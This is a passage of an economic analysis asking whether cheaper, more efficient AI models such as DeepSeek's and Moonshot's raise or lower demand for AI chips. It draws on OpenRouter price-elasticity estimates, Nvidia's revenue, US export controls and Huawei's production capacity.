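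Which side is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. This is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is the same at every price, buyers use $Q = A p^{-\varepsilon}$ tokens at price $p$. $A$ covers everything else that affects demand, such as the quality of the models and the number of applications. Now suppose that computing per token falls to a fraction $k$ of its old level and the price falls to the same fraction. Total computing is computing per token times the number of tokens, so it changes by a factor of

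$$k \times \frac{A (kp)^{-\varepsilon}}{A p^{-\varepsilon}} = k^{1-\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity $\varepsilon$ | Total computing if $k = 0.5$ | If $k = 0.27$ | If $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 3.16 |

A tenfold gain in efficiency thus cuts total computing by 68 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 1 and triples it at 1.5. The middle column uses DeepSeek's estimate for V4-Pro relative to V3.2 on million-token texts.

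The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the price instead falls to a fraction $m$ of its old level, total computing is multiplied by $k\,m^{-\varepsilon}$. If a lab needs a tenth of the computing but only halves its price, total computing falls by 72 percent, even at an elasticity of 1.5. If a price cut comes entirely out of profits, $k$ stays at 1 and total computing rises.

$A$ also changes. If buyers want $g$ times as many tokens at any given price, total computing is multiplied by $g\,k^{1-\varepsilon}$. With $k = 0.1$ and an elasticity of 0.5, computing rises if $g$ is above 3.2. Chip sales can therefore rise sharply even when the elasticity is well below one.

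### How buyers respond to prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison. Several companies often host the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices, so model quality can't explain why one sells more tokens than another. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day gives a price elasticity of 1.11 (standard error 0.22), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Over that range, a tenfold efficiency gain could halve total computing, more than triple it, or have an effect in between.

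Even 1.11 overstates how much demand across the whole market responds to price. A host that cuts its price takes many of its new customers from other hosts of the same model, and those hosts then need fewer chips. OpenRouter's software also sends requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so some of the response doesn't come from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their evidence counts against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because companies take time to decide how to use AI.

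Estimates that compare different models are lower. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. That figure is low mostly because cheap models are often worse. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) adjusts for ability, speed and other features, and estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model.

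Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's releases around January 2025 as a natural experiment, but they got similar results for every eight-week window in their data, so the method was picking up ordinary price differences between models. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity for one model is higher than 0.7. Economic theory also suggests a higher elasticity, because a lab facing an elasticity below one could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and earn more. But the researchers' estimate also includes customers who switch between models, and leaving them out would lower it.

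OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 come closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, customers on OpenRouter could buy two of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at reduced prices. For most of that time, Terra was 60 percent cheaper than before and Luna 90 percent cheaper. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and use of Luna 13.8 times, while the undiscounted Sol rose only 1.1 times. The implied elasticities are

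$$\varepsilon_{\text{Terra}} = \frac{\ln 5.6}{\ln (1/0.4)} \approx 1.9, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{Luna}} = \frac{\ln 13.8}{\ln (1/0.1)} \approx 1.1$$

Lowering the price therefore brought in more money for each of these two models. But about three quarters of their gain in market share came from rival labs, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models. The discounts also had no obvious effect on OpenRouter's total traffic. The two models' combined share rose about 11-fold and their tokens at most 13.8-fold, so total traffic grew by roughly a quarter at most. OpenRouter's normal growth that summer was fast enough to explain an increase of that size.

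OpenRouter also reports that nearly a third of the customers who used the discounted models kept using them after the promotion ended. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because OpenAI permanently cut Luna's list price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent during the promotion.

The growth over several years is not clearly better evidence for the paradox, because the estimated elasticity depends heavily on which price is used. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The price of a given level of ability fell by 71 percent a year, or about 96 percent over the period. If that fall explained all of the growth, the elasticity would be 2.9. But the average price customers paid fell by only 17 percent a year, because many of them moved to better models. Using that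 price gives an elasticity of 19, which is too high to be plausible.

Most of the growth must therefore have come from changes in $A$. With an elasticity of 0.7, the 71 percent annual fall in the price of ability accounts for a tenfold increase in tokens, and other causes account for the remaining 1,400-fold. OpenRouter became better known, developers built more applications, and the models became good enough for new kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving a model's ability by one standard deviation attracts as many buyers as cutting its price fifty-fold.

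The best evidence that cheap models create new use comes from individual releases. Demirer and colleagues find that two cheap, fast models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, took few tokens from existing models, so they seem to have attracted new customers or new uses. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok's case is less clear because a popular coding tool offered it for free.

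### Sales, spending and shortages

Nvidia's revenue has grown in every period of this comparison. The figures for April of both years come from Taboga and the others from Nvidia:

| Quarter ending | Revenue (billion) |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 |
| April 2026 | $82 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 |

Nvidia's net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier.

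The mix of Nvidia's customers has changed too. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else, including smaller AI clouds and industrial firms. Revenue from the second group nearly tripled in a year. By subtraction, revenue from the largest cloud companies grew about 70 percent, so the second group accounted for more than half of the increase. That group includes independent hosts of open models, but it also includes cloud companies that rent chips to closed labs, so it is hard to attribute the growth to open models.

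Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027. That is 12 percent more than in the previous quarter, but because the new quarter has an extra week, revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects growth of about 75 percent in the following fiscal year.

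A few buyers account for most of the spending. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Both figures proved too low. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and by October 2026 Fortune was reporting plans for that year that add up to as much as $740 billion. These totals include buildings, power equipment and warehouses as well as chips.

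Memory makers could not keep up with demand either. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would produce in 2026. Big mixture-of-experts models add to this demand because they need a lot of memory.

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The H100 dates from 2022, and its rent would normally fall as better chips came out, so the increase is hard to reconcile with a surplus of computing power. Rents also reflect current use more closely than orders for new chips do. A company may order new chips for reasons such as fear of falling behind, but it has less reason to rent an old one unless it has work for it.

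### Why the boom does not prove the paradox

Taboga describes this record as the Jevons paradox in practice. The record refutes the strongest forecast of January 2025, that efficient models would soon create a glut of chips. But the paradox applies only if computing rose because each token became cheaper. Taboga also mentions two other causes, reasoning and agents, which make each task use more tokens regardless of their price.

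Agents have had a large effect on demand. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average request from coding agents nearly tripled, from 41,000 to 118,000 tokens. That alone would offset a fall of about two thirds in computing per token, although servers can read much of an agent's text from the cache with little computing. Training and the experiments that precede it also take many chips, and labs don't decide how much of either to do based on DeepSeek's prices.

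The computing behind visible use of Chinese models is also small compared with Nvidia's sales. DeepSeek's figures for one day in early 2025 show 1,814 H800 chips handling 776 billion tokens of input and output. At that rate, the 111 trillion tokens a week that the leading Chinese models processed on OpenRouter in late November 2026 would need

$$\frac{111 \text{ trillion} / 7}{0.776 \text{ trillion}} \times 1{,}814 \approx 37{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

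SemiAnalysis's cost estimate for DeepSeek's servers works out at about $32,000 per chip, so 37,000 chips would cost roughly $1.2 billion. The 40 trillion tokens a day that Fireworks reported in August would take about 94,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion, less than Nvidia sells to data centres in three days.

These estimates are crude. Computing per token varies a lot between models, and hosts keep spare chips for busy hours. OpenRouter and Fireworks cover only part of the market, and the Chinese labs' own apps could be much larger. But even ten times the combined computing of OpenRouter and Fireworks would cost about $42 billion, which is less than half of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a single quarter, and customers buy those chips once and use them for years.

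Chinese models could have had a larger indirect effect. Competition from them may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to train new models sooner, which takes more chips. It may also have forced down the prices of American models, which brings in more users. Neither effect would appear in usage figures for Chinese models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, so it's impossible to say how much of their spending is a response to Chinese models.

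Shortages make the cause even harder to identify. When customers want more chips than factories can make, sales grow only as fast as production, whether demand is slightly above supply or far above it. A more efficient model then lets the same chips serve more people, and no one cancels an order. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, chipmakers might not notice an efficiency gain until the shortage ended.

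R1's effect on chip demand can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had never released it. Nvidia might have sold less because fewer companies would have used AI, or more because each token would have taken more computing. The timing of sales doesn't help much either, because Nvidia's revenue was already rising before Chinese models took most of OpenRouter's traffic in the first half of 2026, and customers often order chips many months before delivery.

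### Moonshot runs out of capacity

The shortage was worse in China. Within days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand. It was still a small company, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June, according to Taboga, or roughly half a percent of Anthropic's a few months later. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so other hosts could not serve the customers it turned away.

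Taboga takes this as proof that a good model is not enough without the capacity to serve it. It also suggests unmet demand for chips. K3 sold at close to American prices and ran slowly, yet more people wanted it than Moonshot could serve. With more chips, Moonshot could have sold more tokens at the same price. DeepSeek introduced a peak-hour surcharge a month later, which suggests that it had a similar problem.

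### What US rules let Chinese labs buy

American export rules are a large part of the reason. DeepSeek's H800s complied with the first controls, as Jin and colleagues note, but the US government barred that chip from China in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the weaker H20 there until April 2025, when the government began requiring a licence for that too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

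The US then loosened its export controls. It allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025. In December, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to review export applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule did not open the Chinese market to the more advanced Blackwell generation.

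Permission to sell in China has not led to large sales for Nvidia, partly because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying its chips. Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January includes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The politics remain unsettled, and at the start of December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was facing questions in Congress about export controls and other matters, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

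### The chips behind V4, K3 and GLM-5

The evidence about which chips the newer models use is patchy, especially for training. DeepSeek's tests of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware show that the model can run on either, but not which one DeepSeek used to train it.

Moonshot used H20s for one of K3's benchmarks, but a benchmark needs far fewer chips than K3's training did. Z.ai is on the US trade blacklist, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. When it released GLM-5 in February 2026, it said the model used Chinese chips for inference, including Huawei's Ascend and products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Inference is easier to move to new hardware than training, which can fail if thousands of chips don't work together for weeks.

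In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, which the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used H800s it acquired lawfully. In December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which had first gone to data centres in other countries. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling far-fetched, but that it follows up every tip.

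Another official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips in China. China's embassy in Washington accused the US of overstretching national security and politicising trade, but did not deny the claim. The officials published no evidence that outsiders could check.

DeepSeek would not have needed smuggled chips for V4-Pro's final training run. The cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could supply the estimated 7.9 million chip-hours in 160 days, and 10,000 H800s could do so in about a month. But earlier experiments and a growing number of users require many more chips, so this estimate doesn't show what chips DeepSeek has.

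Chinese companies can also legally use Nvidia's best hardware by renting it abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips they did not own. The rules at the time generally controlled where a chip went, so renting one in Malaysia or Singapore did not break them. Nvidia counts such a chip as a sale to the data centre's owner, so part of the Chinese labs' demand can appear in its revenue even when its sales to China are zero.

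### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei would be the obvious supplier for everything else, but it can't make enough chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's figure was only a plan, so neither number reliably shows how many chips customers received.

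The 910C is also weaker than Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix machine, with 384 of these chips, performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. Each Huawei chip does about a third as much as each Nvidia chip, and the machine draws almost four times as much power as the rack. China has plenty of electricity, so power use matters less there than the number of chips.

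By that comparison, 600,000 of Huawei's chips would equal fewer than 190,000 GB200s. Even at $60,000 for each chip and its networking, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter would correspond to about 1.8 million chips. Huawei's planned output for a whole year would thus be about a tenth of Nvidia's for one quarter. Huawei's own tests show that its chips serve models of R1's size well enough, but millions of people want to use much bigger models.

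### Who gains when a Chinese model succeeds

Where a customer runs a Chinese model largely determines who sells the extra chips:

| Where the model runs | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|
| American or European host | Nvidia, with some sales for AMD |
| Chinese lab renting chips abroad | Nvidia |
| Chinese lab's own service in China | Huawei and other Chinese makers, as far as they can supply chips |
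| Chinese data centre with existing Nvidia chips | No one until it runs out of capacity |

Open weights help Nvidia because they allow Chinese models to run outside China. A customer Moonshot can't serve may find K3 on an American host, and Nvidia can sell chips to that host without a special licence. Nvidia is investing in this outcome. It has agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer.

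The effect on Nvidia also depends on which chips the customer's previous model ran on. Anthropic does much of its work on Amazon's and Google's chips, and Google runs Gemini on its own chips. In a hypothetical case, a job on a closed model takes 100 units of computing, 40 of them on Nvidia chips. The customer moves the job to an open model that needs only 60 units, 54 of them on Nvidia chips. Total computing falls by 40 percent, but the amount done on Nvidia chips rises by 35 percent, so a cheap model could reduce the world's need for chips while increasing demand for Nvidia's.

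The reverse could happen within China. If Chinese labs tune each new model for Ascend first, and Huawei can produce enough chips, the success of those models in China will build a market that Nvidia may find hard to enter even if Washington lifts every restriction. As more programmers learn Huawei's software, each new model will be easier to move to Huawei's chips. This is the main argument for letting Nvidia sell more to China. The main argument against it is that Chinese labs lack chips more than anything else, as Moonshot's pause showed.

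### How demand could still fall short

Efficiency will become a bigger threat to chip sales once the shortage ends. The price of a given level of ability has been falling by 71 percent a year. If the computing needed for it falls equally fast and the elasticity of demand is 0.7, total computing shrinks by about 31 percent a year. Demand would have to grow by 45 percent a year for other reasons to offset that. Agents have provided far more growth than that so far, but their requests can't keep getting longer forever, and companies can hand over only so much work in a year.

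Nvidia's supply commitments, mainly promises to pay for components and manufacturing, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. That would cover more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate, but a much shorter period if sales grow as Nvidia expects. If customers cancelled orders, Nvidia could have to write off chips and components on a far larger scale than it did with the H20.

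The labs' income is less secure than their growth suggests. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses 96 percent of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less in dollars, because the market had grown twelvefold. If the market had only tripled, that model would have lost about three quarters of its revenue. A lab that had borrowed to buy chips based on last year's sales would then be in trouble, even though demand for tokens was still rising quickly.

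Chinese models add to this risk, though perhaps less through their low prices than most commentators assume. Zhang and colleagues attribute almost none of the lost share to price cuts on older models. Customers leave because a better model has come out, and Chinese labs now supply many of the newer models. A lab that is losing customers can respond by training its next model sooner, which means buying more chips, for as long as investors will pay for them.

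By the autumn of 2026, doubts about returns had made investors less willing to fund new data centres. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Investors also worried about higher borrowing costs and political opposition to data centres. Both could reduce chip sales directly, even if demand for tokens stayed high, because developers who can't get loans or building permits don't order chips.
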